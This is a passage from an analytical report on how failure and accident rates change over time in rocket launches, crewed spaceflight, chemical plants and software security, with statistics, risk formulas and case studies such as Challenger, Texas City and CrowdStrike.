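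The failure rate depends on the definition used, as with airlines. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* gives 403 failures in 7,390 attempts, or 5.5%, because it counts only launches that did not reach orbit. Orbital Radar's 7.0% also includes satellites left in the wrong orbit. The record of early launches is more complete now than it was at the time, because the Soviet Union kept its failures secret. Chang notes that many became known in the West only after 1991.

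Dinkel and Hark (2017), in *An Assessment of Launch Failures from 1989*, forecast that the worldwide launch failure rate would not fall below 1 in 25 by 2030. The rate is already slightly lower than that. Orbital Radar lists 20 failures for 2025 and the first ten months of 2026, about 1 in 29 launches.

SpaceX's Falcon 9 accounts for the difference. According to Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026), Falcon 9 made 165 of the 329 launch attempts in 2025, and none of those flights is on the list of failures. All other rockets together failed about once in 14 launches, a worse rate than the world average in the 1970s.

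### Why first flights fail

The industry's failure rate stays up because companies and countries keep introducing new rockets, which fail most often. The risk analysts Seth Guikema and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell estimated in 2005 that about a third of first flights and a quarter of second flights had failed. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) found a much lower rate for the first two flights, 15 failures in 151. But it counted only American developers with at least five previous successful launches, and it treated modified versions of old rockets as new.

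Some faults appear only when the whole rocket flies, even if engineers have tested its engines and computers on the ground. Europe's Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its flight software was written for the launch conditions of the older Ariane 4, and nobody had tested it on the new rocket's trajectory. Ariane 5 moved sideways much faster than Ariane 4, so a number grew too large for the software to handle, causing the main and backup guidance units to shut down.

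After a failure, engineers find the cause and remove it. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, fitted the early decline with

p(n) = p₀·e^(−0.018n)

where p₀ is the starting probability of losing the vehicle and n is the number of flights. The probability halves about every 39 flights. They found the same speed for every rocket they examined, but very different starting points: 0.72 for the Soviet family that includes Soyuz, 0.43 for the American Atlas and 0.36 for Delta. Delta started lower because its designers replaced parts that had proved unreliable in its predecessor, Thor, which lost five of its first ten flights.

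Risk stops falling quickly once the unexpected problems are gone. The remaining risks are ones engineers already know about, and the Soyuz family took about 770 flights to halve them.

*Statistical Reliability Estimation of Space Launch Vehicles* (Wagenblast, 2024) also found that rocket families with many launches succeed more often. Part of this correlation is survivorship bias, since customers abandon a rocket that keeps failing.

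### One failure in three flights

A new rocket that has failed once in its first three flights has a success rate of 67% so far, but three flights are very little evidence. A Bayesian estimate combines those results with a prior, which is how likely each possible success rate seemed before the first flight.

UBC MDS's *Lecture 7* uses the simplest prior for a single rocket, in which every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After s successes in n flights, the expected success rate is then

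(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With s = 2 and n = 3, this is 3/5, or 60%. The 95% interval runs from 19% to 93%, so the data barely distinguish a terrible rocket from a good one.

That prior uses no information about other rockets. A forecaster could instead start from Cross and Vesely's record of about 90% success and count it as ten flights, with nine successes and one failure. Adding the three real flights gives 11 successes in 13, or 85%, with an interval from 62% to 98%. The weight of ten flights is a judgement. A forecaster who thinks the new rocket closely resembles the old ones should use a larger weight, and one who thinks the developer is inexperienced should use a smaller weight or a lower starting rate.

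Both estimates assume the success rate stays constant, which is probably too pessimistic if engineers have found and fixed the fault. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times in a row. Its fourth flight reached orbit, though the simple formula would have given it a 20% chance of success.

### Falcon 9, the newcomers and Starship

The prior hardly matters for a rocket with a long record. By November 30, 2026, the Falcon 9 family, including Falcon Heavy, had flown 721 times with two losses and one partial failure. Another Falcon 9 exploded on the pad before launch. The simple formula gives a success rate of 99.4%.

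Falcon 9 was not unusually reliable at first. Its first two versions had one loss and one partial failure in 20 flights, while later versions have had one loss in 701 flights.

Newcomers are still failing, as the older record would suggest. *Small Launchers 2025* (Kulu, 2025) describes the first orbital attempts by Isar Aerospace in Europe and Gilmour Space in Australia as important milestones, but both rockets failed. Japan's Kairos appears three times on Orbital Radar's list. Experienced or well-funded companies have trouble too. Blue Origin's New Glenn appears twice within six weeks in spring 2026, and United Launch Alliance's Vulcan has been on hold since a failure in November.

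The record of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, is harder to judge because SpaceX flies early versions without a crew and expects to lose some. Orbital Radar lists four of its tests as failures, two in 2023 and two in 2025. Starship first reached orbit in its 14th test on September 28, 2026, but an engine had shut down early and SpaceX cut the mission short, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026).

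On Starship's 15th test, in November, the upper stage released 26 satellites in orbit and returned to the launch tower, whose mechanical arms caught it for the first time. SpaceX lost the booster. PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) reports that it exploded, while Xinhua reports that it splashed down in the Gulf of Mexico. The launch succeeded under Chang's definition because the payload reached orbit, but it did not meet SpaceX's own aim of catching both stages.

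### Deaths in crewed spaceflight

People had made 417 spaceflights, including suborbital flights, by November 24, 2026. Four missions killed their crews: Soyuz 1 in 1967 (one death), Soyuz 11 in 1971 (three), and the Space Shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 (seven each). That is about one fatal flight in 100 and one death per 23 flights. The 1967 crash of a US rocket plane adds another death under the American definition of space, which starts at 50 miles.

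The Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two. It carried 355 different people, who filled about 850 seats. One in 25 of those people died on it, or one for every 61 seats filled. World airlines had one death per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–22, so a seat on the Shuttle was more than 200,000 times as dangerous as a seat on an airline flight.

Crewed Soyuz launches failed in 1975, 1983 and 2018, and all three crews survived because their capsule could separate from the rocket. The Shuttle had ejection seats only on its first flights. Big Think reports that NASA provided no escape option on later flights because it expected the test flights to resolve "all unknowns".

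### What NASA believed about the Shuttle

In 2011 Teri Hamlin of NASA estimated how dangerous each earlier flight had been, using a risk model built from the whole programme's experience. Orr (2015) quotes the results for the first flight and one of the last, and collectSPACE gives the earlier estimates.

| Source of estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| Managers in the early years | 1 in 100,000 |
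| Engineers in the early years | about 1 in 100 |
| Hindsight, first flight (1981) | 1 in 12 |
| Hindsight, STS-133 (2011) | 1 in 90 |
| Actual losses, all flights | 1 in 68 |

The chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights was about one in a million by the managers' figure and 39% by the engineers' figure.

The physicist Richard Feynman criticized the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 in an appendix to the report of the Challenger inquiry. At that risk, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. He compared the figure with the record of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's two boosters. About 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or 1 in 24. He thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100 per booster, the two boosters alone would put the risk at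 about 1 in 50 per flight.

The engineers were also too optimistic if the hindsight estimates are right, but those estimates may be too high. The NASA study put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, according to collectSPACE. At those rates, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger would have been only about 7%. NASA may have been lucky, or a model built after two disasters may give too much weight to the faults that caused them.

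*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Space Shuttle's risk barely changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main hazards, and then fell in steps after accidents revealed them. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

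A formal risk assessment would have helped only partly. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time.

### O-rings, foam and the normalization of deviance

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each Shuttle booster. Engineers found after several flights that hot gas had eroded the rings, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage, judged it acceptable and kept flying. On one flight the gas burned through a third of a ring's radius, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

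On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning because cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. Managers overruled them, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". An organisation sees a problem that breaks its safety rules, nothing terrible happens, and it gradually comes to treat the problem as normal. Each safe flight makes the next one easier to approve. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that Vaughan believed managers sincerely thought the launch was safe, and rejected the view that they had knowingly gambled with lives. By then, people who wanted to delay had to prove that flying was dangerous, when those who wanted to fly should have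 had to prove it was safe.

Foam insulation had also broken off the fuel tank and hit the orbiter on many flights, although the design rules forbade it, and NASA came to treat the damage as a repair job. In 2003 a piece of foam punched a hole in the front edge of Columbia's wing, and hot gas entered through it during re-entry.

The main criticism of Vaughan's account is that it excuses the people in charge. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that it uses culture to explain what was really an exercise of power, since Thiokol's engineers did see the danger and managers under schedule pressure had the authority to overrule them. Vaughan's idea is also hard to use for prediction, because organisations tolerate oddities all the time and researchers mostly look for tolerated warnings after a disaster. Barkett and colleagues, who apply the idea to AI companies, acknowledge that their cases show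 how the process works and "not how often they end in failure".

### Too few flights to become as safe as airlines

Airlines make as many flights every six minutes as there have been crewed spaceflights since 1961. It takes 39 flights to halve a new rocket's risk. The Shuttle averaged between four and five flights a year, so it would have needed nearly nine years to make that many. Falcon 9 made that many in about three months of 2025.

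The small number of flights also makes safety hard to prove. Dinkel and Hark use the "rule of three", which says that if nothing goes wrong in n flights, the 95% upper limit on the risk per flight is about 3/n. Showing that a spacecraft loses its crew less than once in 1,000 flights would therefore take about 3,000 flights without such a loss, seven times the number of crewed flights so far.

Design changes shorten the useful record further. In a guide for analysts, the FAA tells them to account for every previous flight and for changes to the vehicle, because an altered rocket is partly a new one. The Shuttle became more dangerous after more than 80 flights because of the change to its foam. Airlines avoid much of this problem by flying thousands of nearly identical planes.

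Crewed flights can benefit from some of the experience gained in cargo launches. Astronauts on a Falcon 9 ride a type of rocket that has already launched hundreds of satellites. But that experience applies only to the ascent, and 11 of the 18 people killed on the four fatal missions died during the return to Earth.

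## Chemical plants, and whether fewer small accidents mean fewer disasters

Thousands of chemical plants run day and night, so they produce far more accident data than crewed spacecraft. But most of the data is about small accidents, and the main fear is a rare explosion or gas release that kills many people at once. There is only weak evidence that a plant with fewer small accidents is less likely to have a disaster, although safety managers have often assumed so. The evidence is stronger for small accidents that could themselves have grown into a disaster.

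### Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal

On June 1, 1974, a chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded and killed 28 workers. Engineers had removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, without properly checking that it could take the pressure. The pipe gave way, and a cloud of flammable vapour escaped and ignited. Britain set up an expert committee on major hazards, and chemical companies began to require a formal safety review before anyone modified a plant.

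On July 10, 1976, a reactor overheated at a plant near Seveso in northern Italy. A cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, drifted over nearby homes. Nobody died at the time, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. The European Community responded with the Seveso Directive of 1982. The directive requires governments to report major accidents to the European Commission, which analyses them and keeps a register, according to CORDIS's *The first ten years of MARS major accident reporting system*.

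A far worse accident happened in Bhopal, India, on the night of December 2, 1984. Water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant, and about 40 tonnes of toxic gas spread over neighbourhoods where people were asleep. The tank's refrigeration was off, and the equipment for absorbing or burning escaped gas was out of service or too small. The state government attributed 3,787 deaths to the leak, but other estimates exceed 15,000. India passed a broad environmental protection law in 1986. That same year, the US Congress required companies to tell communities about the dangerous chemicals they hold, and in 1990 it ordered federal rules to prevent chemical accidents.

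### Major accidents since the 1980s

The European register, now called eMARS, gives the number of major accidents, and governments also report how many sites the directive covers. Together they allow a rough accident rate:

| Years | Major accidents per year | Sites covered | Accidents per 1,000 sites per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–93 | 18 (all reports) | | |
| 2000–14 | 28 | 10,314 in 2011 | 2.7 |
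| 2014–18 | 33 | 11,297 in 2014 | 2.9 |
| 2019–22 | under 22 | 11,059 in 2022 | under 2.0 |

The figures for 1984–93 come from CORDIS. The European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017) gives 421 major accidents for 2000–14 and an average of 30 a year, but 421 over 15 years is about 28 a year. The later averages come from EU Reporter and from slides by Maureen Wood, who studies chemical accidents for the Commission. The site counts also come from the Commission, with the 2022 count taken from a later report.

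The rate was roughly flat from 2000 to 2018. The higher count after 1993 doesn't show that plants became more dangerous, because the EU had grown from 12 countries to 28 by 2013.

The drop after 2018 is too large to be due to luck alone. At 33 a year, there would have been about 132 accidents in four years, but there were fewer than 88. EU Reporter says these accidents also did less damage. But the United Kingdom left the EU in those years, and countries often report accidents late. The pandemic also cut production at many plants. It may have made some plants less safe, since Wood lists accidents that happened partly because nobody was there to check a colleague's work.

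In the United States, people disagree even about whether accidents are rising or falling. Sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances must report accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under its Risk Management Program. According to Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. At that rate they halve about every ten years, similar to the rate for airlines, though this estimate uses only two years of data. The programme covers about 12,000 sites, so the 2023 figure is about seven accidents per 1,000 sites. The European rate is lower partly because a single injury can be enough to require a report in the United States.

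EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes relaxing parts of a stricter 2024 rule and cites the decline as evidence that the older rules were working. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) objects that data ending in 2023 cannot be used to judge a rule from 2024, and notes that 335 accidents in those ten years affected people or property outside the plant. The objection is right about the effect of the 2024 rule, but the data can still show whether accidents were falling without it.

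Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* reports on an analysis that found a rise in accidents. Counts vary a lot with the definition of an incident. A campaign coalition quoted in The Daily Climate's *EPA announces stricter rules to prevent chemicals incidents* (2024) estimates one chemical incident every other day, or about 180 a year, more than twice the EPA's figure for 2023.

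The usual source for the most expensive accidents is a ranking by the insurance broker Marsh, which adjusts property damage for inflation. The latest edition, *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry*, covers 1974 to 2025 and adds only one new loss, a California refinery fire in February 2025 that cost about $950 million. The previous edition added 14, though some of those were from earlier years.

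A single edition is weak evidence of a trend. In February 2010, Insurance Journal's *Marsh Concludes Energy Sector Applies Risk Lessons from Past Losses* (2010) reported that Marsh had concluded major losses were becoming fewer and less severe. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded eight weeks later. Eight of the hundred largest losses happened in 2018–19, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Largest losses for energy sector occurred in past two years* (2020). Only two happened in 2020–21, according to ProgramBusiness' *COVID-19 and effective business planning drive down major energy sector losses*.

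These swings are about what chance would produce. A hundred losses in 52 years is about four every two years. At a steady rate, a two-year period would have one or none about 10% of the time, and eight or more about 4% of the time. A few such extremes are unsurprising across 26 two-year periods.

Marsh's list also has no measure of exposure, so it can't be used to calculate the rate of large losses. The industry has grown since 1974, so a steady number of large losses would mean a falling rate. The list leaves out deaths too, so it would greatly understate a disaster like Bhopal, where the gas killed thousands of people but destroyed little of the plant.

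Marsh's engineers classed 91% of the causes of the accidents as long known, such as missed inspections and poor control of maintenance work, and only 9% as new. Companies had therefore mostly failed to act on what the industry already knew. In the early days of steamboats, by contrast, even the experts did not know why boilers burst.

### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that the ratio was fixed and that small and large accidents had the same causes, so preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones.

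Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original records are lost. The ratio was for 330 accidents of the same kind, a condition that later users often dropped. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015), a review of research on why safety improvements stall, reports that Heinrich also blamed 88% of accidents on workers' unsafe acts.

It matters a great deal whether the accidents are of the same kind. Suppose a plant has n₁ small accidents of one kind each year, n₂ of another, and so on, and that an accident of kind i has a probability pᵢ of turning into a disaster. The expected number of disasters per year is

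D = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

A hypothetical plant has 200 slips and falls a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a disaster, and ten leaks of flammable gas, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. D, the expected number of disasters a year, is then 0.0102, or about one a century. If the managers halve the number of slips and falls while leaks rise to 15, the total number of accidents drops by 45%, from 210 to 115, but the risk of disaster rises by 48%, because nearly all of it came from the leaks.

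### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tall distillation tower while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The excess liquid flowed into a drum with a chimney open to the air and gushed out of the top. Its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Those who died were contractors working in and around temporary offices near the unit.

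The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It distinguished personal safety, which covers falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control. The panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence of good process safety, which "created a false sense of confidence" (quoted by the blog Spewing Forth, 2007).

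The panel's consultants found that the equipment was actually in much worse condition. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* lists dangerously thin pipes that the company had ignored, overdue equipment tests and a failure to learn from near misses at all five sites. Injury rates don't reflect such problems until they cause an accident, such as a corroded pipe bursting and hurting someone.

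The Deepwater Horizon oil rig is a similar case. On April 20, 2010, gas and oil surged up from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the rig, killing 11 workers. Dekker and Pitzer write that the rig had supposedly gone six years without an injury. Senior managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on its safety record. Hours before the explosion, the crew misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed. Transocean later called 2010 its best year for safety, based on its injury statistics.

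Dekker and Pitzer cite other companies that had good injury records before a disaster, including the owner of a Texas fertilizer plant that exploded in 2013 and killed 15 people. These cases show that a company with a low injury rate can still have a disaster. They can't show that a low rate makes disasters more likely, because researchers picked them after the disasters happened, and many companies with equally good records have never had one.

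### Reported incidents and deaths

Dekker and Pitzer cite an industry-wide study of Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991. It found that more workers died where people reported fewer incidents, with a correlation of −0.82 between reported incidents and deaths.

One likely reason is under-reporting, which affects small accidents far more than deaths. Bonuses for low injury rates make this worse, because workers who report an injury may cost their colleagues money. A low incident count at a company with such bonuses may partly reflect workers' fear of reporting injuries.

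Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested the idea on airlines in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They measured passenger risk by the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight:

Q = V/N

N is the number of flights, and V adds up the share of passengers killed on each. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2. For major US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996, Barnett and Wang compared Q with the rate of nonfatal events per 100,000 departures:

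| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

These numbers are negative, meaning that airlines with more nonfatal events had slightly lower death risk. If small events predicted deaths, the numbers would be positive. Barnett (1997) remarked of the same figures that leaving out the minor events made the indicator worse, although one might expect the more serious events to be a better guide.

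Dekker and Pitzer go too far in taking this to mean that passengers face more risk on airlines that report fewer incidents. There were only about ten major US airlines, and a correlation across ten data points has to be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Barnett and Wang did not report a significance test.

The test also could not have worked if the airlines were equally safe, because no indicator could then have predicted which would have more deaths. In the same article, Barnett and Wang found no significant difference in death risk between the seven largest long-established airlines. Measured by V, USAir had more than half of the group's losses in 1987–96 but only 19% of the group's flights. But if all the airlines had been equally safe, one of them would still have had a share of losses that large about 11% of the time. In the previous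 decade, USAir's risk had been only about a fifth of the others'. The study therefore doesn't support the triangle, but it is only weak evidence against it.

Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled on the major US airlines, while passenger death risk fell by a factor of three. Better reporting probably explains part of the increase, since NASA's confidential reporting system and similar efforts began in those years. Barnett and Wang still think airlines should study every incident to prevent the next one. They object only to using the counts to measure an airline's safety.

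### When few accidents are left

Amalberti (2013), in *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, argues that small failures become less useful for predicting accidents as an industry gets safer. Engineers remove the common causes first, so the remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of events, which may have little to do with the small failures on record. Strict procedures prevent most errors, but staff then rarely face difficult situations and lose practice at handling them. Amalberti thinks the remaining accidents in very safe systems happen partly because the systems have become too rigid to adapt.

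The 737 MAX crashes fit this description fairly well, since the software behind them was there to keep the plane's handling within certification rules.

But safety does not seem to stop improving at the limit Amalberti suggested in earlier work, about one disaster per ten million operations. The risk of death per boarding on the world's airlines is already somewhat below one in ten million, and about an eighth of that in the safer groups of countries. Airlines have also kept learning from small failures, partly by collecting far more data about each flight than they did in the 1990s. His argument is better as a warning about which accidents will remain than as a forecast that progress will end.

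Amalberti also points to a bias in safety research. He found that about three quarters of 2,072 articles on models of safety from 1990 to 2010 dealt with five large industries, including nuclear power, aviation and chemicals. Only 42 of the articles were original studies of much more dangerous work, such as mining and fishing. Ideas from very safe industries may therefore not suit a technology that still fails often.

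### Small failures of the same physical kind

The case for learning from small accidents is much stronger when they could have developed into the disaster itself. Before the Texas City explosion, the same unit had released flammable vapour from its chimney in eight serious incidents, and operators had overfilled the tower during most earlier restarts. Four months before the Macondo blowout on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon rig, gas surged up a well beneath another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after its crew had also accepted a pressure test as successful. That crew managed to close the well, but the lesson did not reach the Deepwater Horizon crew. The eroded O-rings before Challenger and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island were similar warnings.

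Hindsight makes these examples look more convincing than they are, because nobody makes a similar list of stuck valves that led to nothing.

Systematic evidence from a 2004 study of British railways by Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf partly supports the idea that near misses and serious accidents share causes, although Dekker and Pitzer cite the study when they argue that the idea lacks solid support. Wright and van der Schaaf sorted causes into 21 types, and only three differed significantly in frequency between near misses, accidents with damage, and accidents with injuries or deaths. If causes are shared, fixing the causes of near misses should also help prevent deaths, but this doesn't prove that a rise in near misses predicts a rise in deaths.

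The US nuclear regulator tries to measure how close each event came to disaster. In its Accident Sequence Precursor program, described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster*, analysts select events from the reports that plants must submit. For each event, they estimate the probability that it would have gone on to damage the core, given the safety systems that were still working. This is an estimate of p in the formula above. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of core damage then counts as much as a thousand events with a one-in-a-million chance each.

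These estimates depend on risk models, which can leave out whole chains of failure, but they are still much better than counting all incidents as equally dangerous. Gnoni, Marais and Saleh point out that people can learn from a near miss without the harm an accident causes.

The oil and chemical industries took a simpler approach after Texas City. The Chemical Safety Board had called on BP to improve its incident reporting and adopt new safety indicators. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard set of process-safety indicators in four tiers. The top two count leaks and other releases by their size and consequences. The third covers cases where a process went outside its safe limits or an emergency device had to activate, and the fourth covers failures of routine discipline, such as overdue inspections.

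These indicators make sense because a large explosion usually starts with a leak, and a leak often starts with a process running outside its limits. It is hard to prove directly that they predict disasters, because explosions like the one at Texas City are so rare that a single company could use the indicators for decades without having one.

Records of small accidents can help people estimate the risk of disasters if the small accidents are early steps in the same chain of failures, and if the later safeguards are about as reliable as before. A plant with half as many leaks is not necessarily safer if its gas alarms have stopped working. The same conditions apply when people treat minor AI incidents as warnings of larger ones.

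People also have to record the events consistently, which is easier when recording is automatic. Airlines now analyse flight data for unstable landings and other deviations that the crew may never have reported, and a pressure sensor in a refinery logs a dangerous reading even if the shift supervisor is reluctant to report it.

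## Software and cybersecurity, where total harm kept growing

Software resembles AI more closely than any other technology with a long record of failures. AI systems are themselves software, so companies can copy them at almost no cost, change them overnight and run one version on millions of machines. Reported financial losses from online crime were over a thousand times as large in 2025 as in 2001, and the number of newly disclosed security flaws more than doubled in 2026. Part of this growth comes from wider use, more reporting and better detection, and some surveys that come closer to measuring risk per person or company show improvement.

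### More flaws, or more people looking for them

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a system. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* tracks the international catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, which gained 14,287 entries in 2020, 47,801 in 2025 and 106,057 in the first eleven months of 2026. The January–November count of entries rated critical, the most severe grade, more than tripled from 2025 to 2026. In February 2026, FIRST, an association of security teams, forecast about 59,000 entries for the year, with a 90% interval reaching 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). At November's pace, the year's total will exceed the top of that range.

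A disclosed flaw is more like a crack that an inspector finds in a boiler than an accident, and the count rises when inspectors look harder. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributed the unexpectedly high count in the first four months almost entirely to two organisations that had expanded their reporting. AI then added many more flaws to the count. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws on its own, and by late May the company reported that it had helped find more than ten thousand serious ones. Most of these flaws had presumably been in the software for some time. Repairing them makes the software safer, but publishing them also shows attackers where to look until everyone has installed the repairs.

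Attackers seem to use only a small share of disclosed flaws. According to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse*, the US government's list of flaws with confirmed attacks gained about 186 entries in 2024 and 245 in 2025, and was on course for about 300 in 2026. That would be a rise of about a fifth in a year when disclosures more than doubled. But Trend Micro, which sells security software, expected only 66,000 disclosures in 2026, so its projection of 300 entries may also be out of date.

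### Larger losses per complaint

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the longest series on losses. It covers complaints to the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The last column shows the average loss per complaint.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 49,711 | $17.8 million | $360 |
| 2005 | 231,493 | $183 million | $790 |
| 2015 | 288,012 | $1.1 billion | $3,800 |
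| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | $5,300 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

Between 2020 and 2025, losses grew fivefold but complaints grew by only 27%, so nearly all the growth came from larger losses per complaint. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase in losses per complaint.

Most of this money has little to do with faulty software. Online fraud, such as fake investments, accounts for 85% of the losses. Crimes the FBI groups as cyber threats, including company data breaches and ransomware (malicious software that locks a computer until its owner pays), caused about $520 million in losses, or 2.5% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the FBI's $32 million figure for ransomware normally omits lost business, wages and equipment, and some victims don't report an amount.

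The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, about seven times the reported amount, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026). The estimate builds on the FBI's data, so its 26% annual rise is not independent evidence of a trend.

Surveys measure risk better because they also count victims who never file a complaint. *Computer misuse incidents fall 21% in latest crime survey data* gives about 686,000 cases of computer misuse in England and Wales in the year to September 2025, mostly unauthorised access to personal information. That is 61% fewer than in the year to March 2017, which means cases halved about every six years. Newer figures from the Office for National Statistics, up to June 2026, still show a general decline in computer misuse since 2017 but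 an increase in fraud. Criminals may have switched from breaking into computers to deceiving the people who use them.

Somewhat fewer British businesses also report attacks. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Reuters' *Over 40% of UK firms suffered cyber attack last year, survey finds* (2026) reports that the share was the same a year earlier and 50% in 2023/24. Computer Weekly reports that the share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1% in a year. The survey misses attacks that nobody noticed.

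Outages are harder to track. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, asks operators whether they had an outage in the previous three years, and the share reporting one fell from 78% in 2020 to 53% in 2024. But that share doesn't show how many people lose service. Failures at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 and at the network company Cloudflare a month later each disrupted many websites and apps at once.

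### Data breaches and the heavy tail

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found no increase in the size or frequency of American data breaches since 2005. They used a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit. They estimated that the average malicious breach exposed about 5,200 records in 2005 and 4,600 in 2015, according to Pacific Standard's *The Non-Rise of the Massive Data Breach*. A few enormous breaches had made the yearly averages vary enough to look like a trend. Companies stored far more data in 2015 than in 2005, so the risk per stored record had probably fallen.

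Schneier's *Evidence Shows Data Breaches Not Increasing* reports a possible explanation that the researchers borrowed from biology, the Red Queen hypothesis, in which competing species keep evolving without either getting ahead. Defenders and attackers may likewise have improved at about the same pace.

Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette had been gloomier in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010). They found that the number of personal records exposed in a breach follows a Pareto distribution, like the cost of nuclear accidents, with an exponent b of about 0.7. When b is below 1, the total number of records exposed in n breaches grows roughly as n^(1/b), because more breaches bring more chances of a gigantic one. With b at 0.7, doubling the number of breaches multiplies the total by about 2.7, so total harm can grow faster than the number of breaches even if the typical breach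 stays the same size. Edwards and his colleagues instead fitted a log-normal distribution, which also produces very large breaches but has a finite average, so in the long run the total grows only in proportion to the number of breaches.

Both results are old now, and later evidence is less reassuring than the 2016 paper. In 2016, Spencer Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records and that this limit would grow by half in five years. By the end of that year, Yahoo had disclosed breaches of 500 million and one billion accounts, and later raised the second figure to three billion. Maochao Xu and colleagues, in *Modeling and Predicting Cyber Hacking Breaches* (2018), found that hacking breaches up to 2017 had become more frequent but not larger. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit, counted nearly 800 breaches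 in 2015 and about 3,200 in 2023. Some of that rise reflects stricter reporting, since by 2018 every American state required companies to notify victims.

### One faulty update, 8.5 million crashes

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program check a 21st piece of input when the program supplied only 20, so it read memory outside its limits and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand.

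A fault in a shared program can stop thousands of organisations on the same morning, whereas an exploding boiler damaged one boat. CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone at once, but it later began releasing such updates in stages so that a fault shows up on a few machines first.

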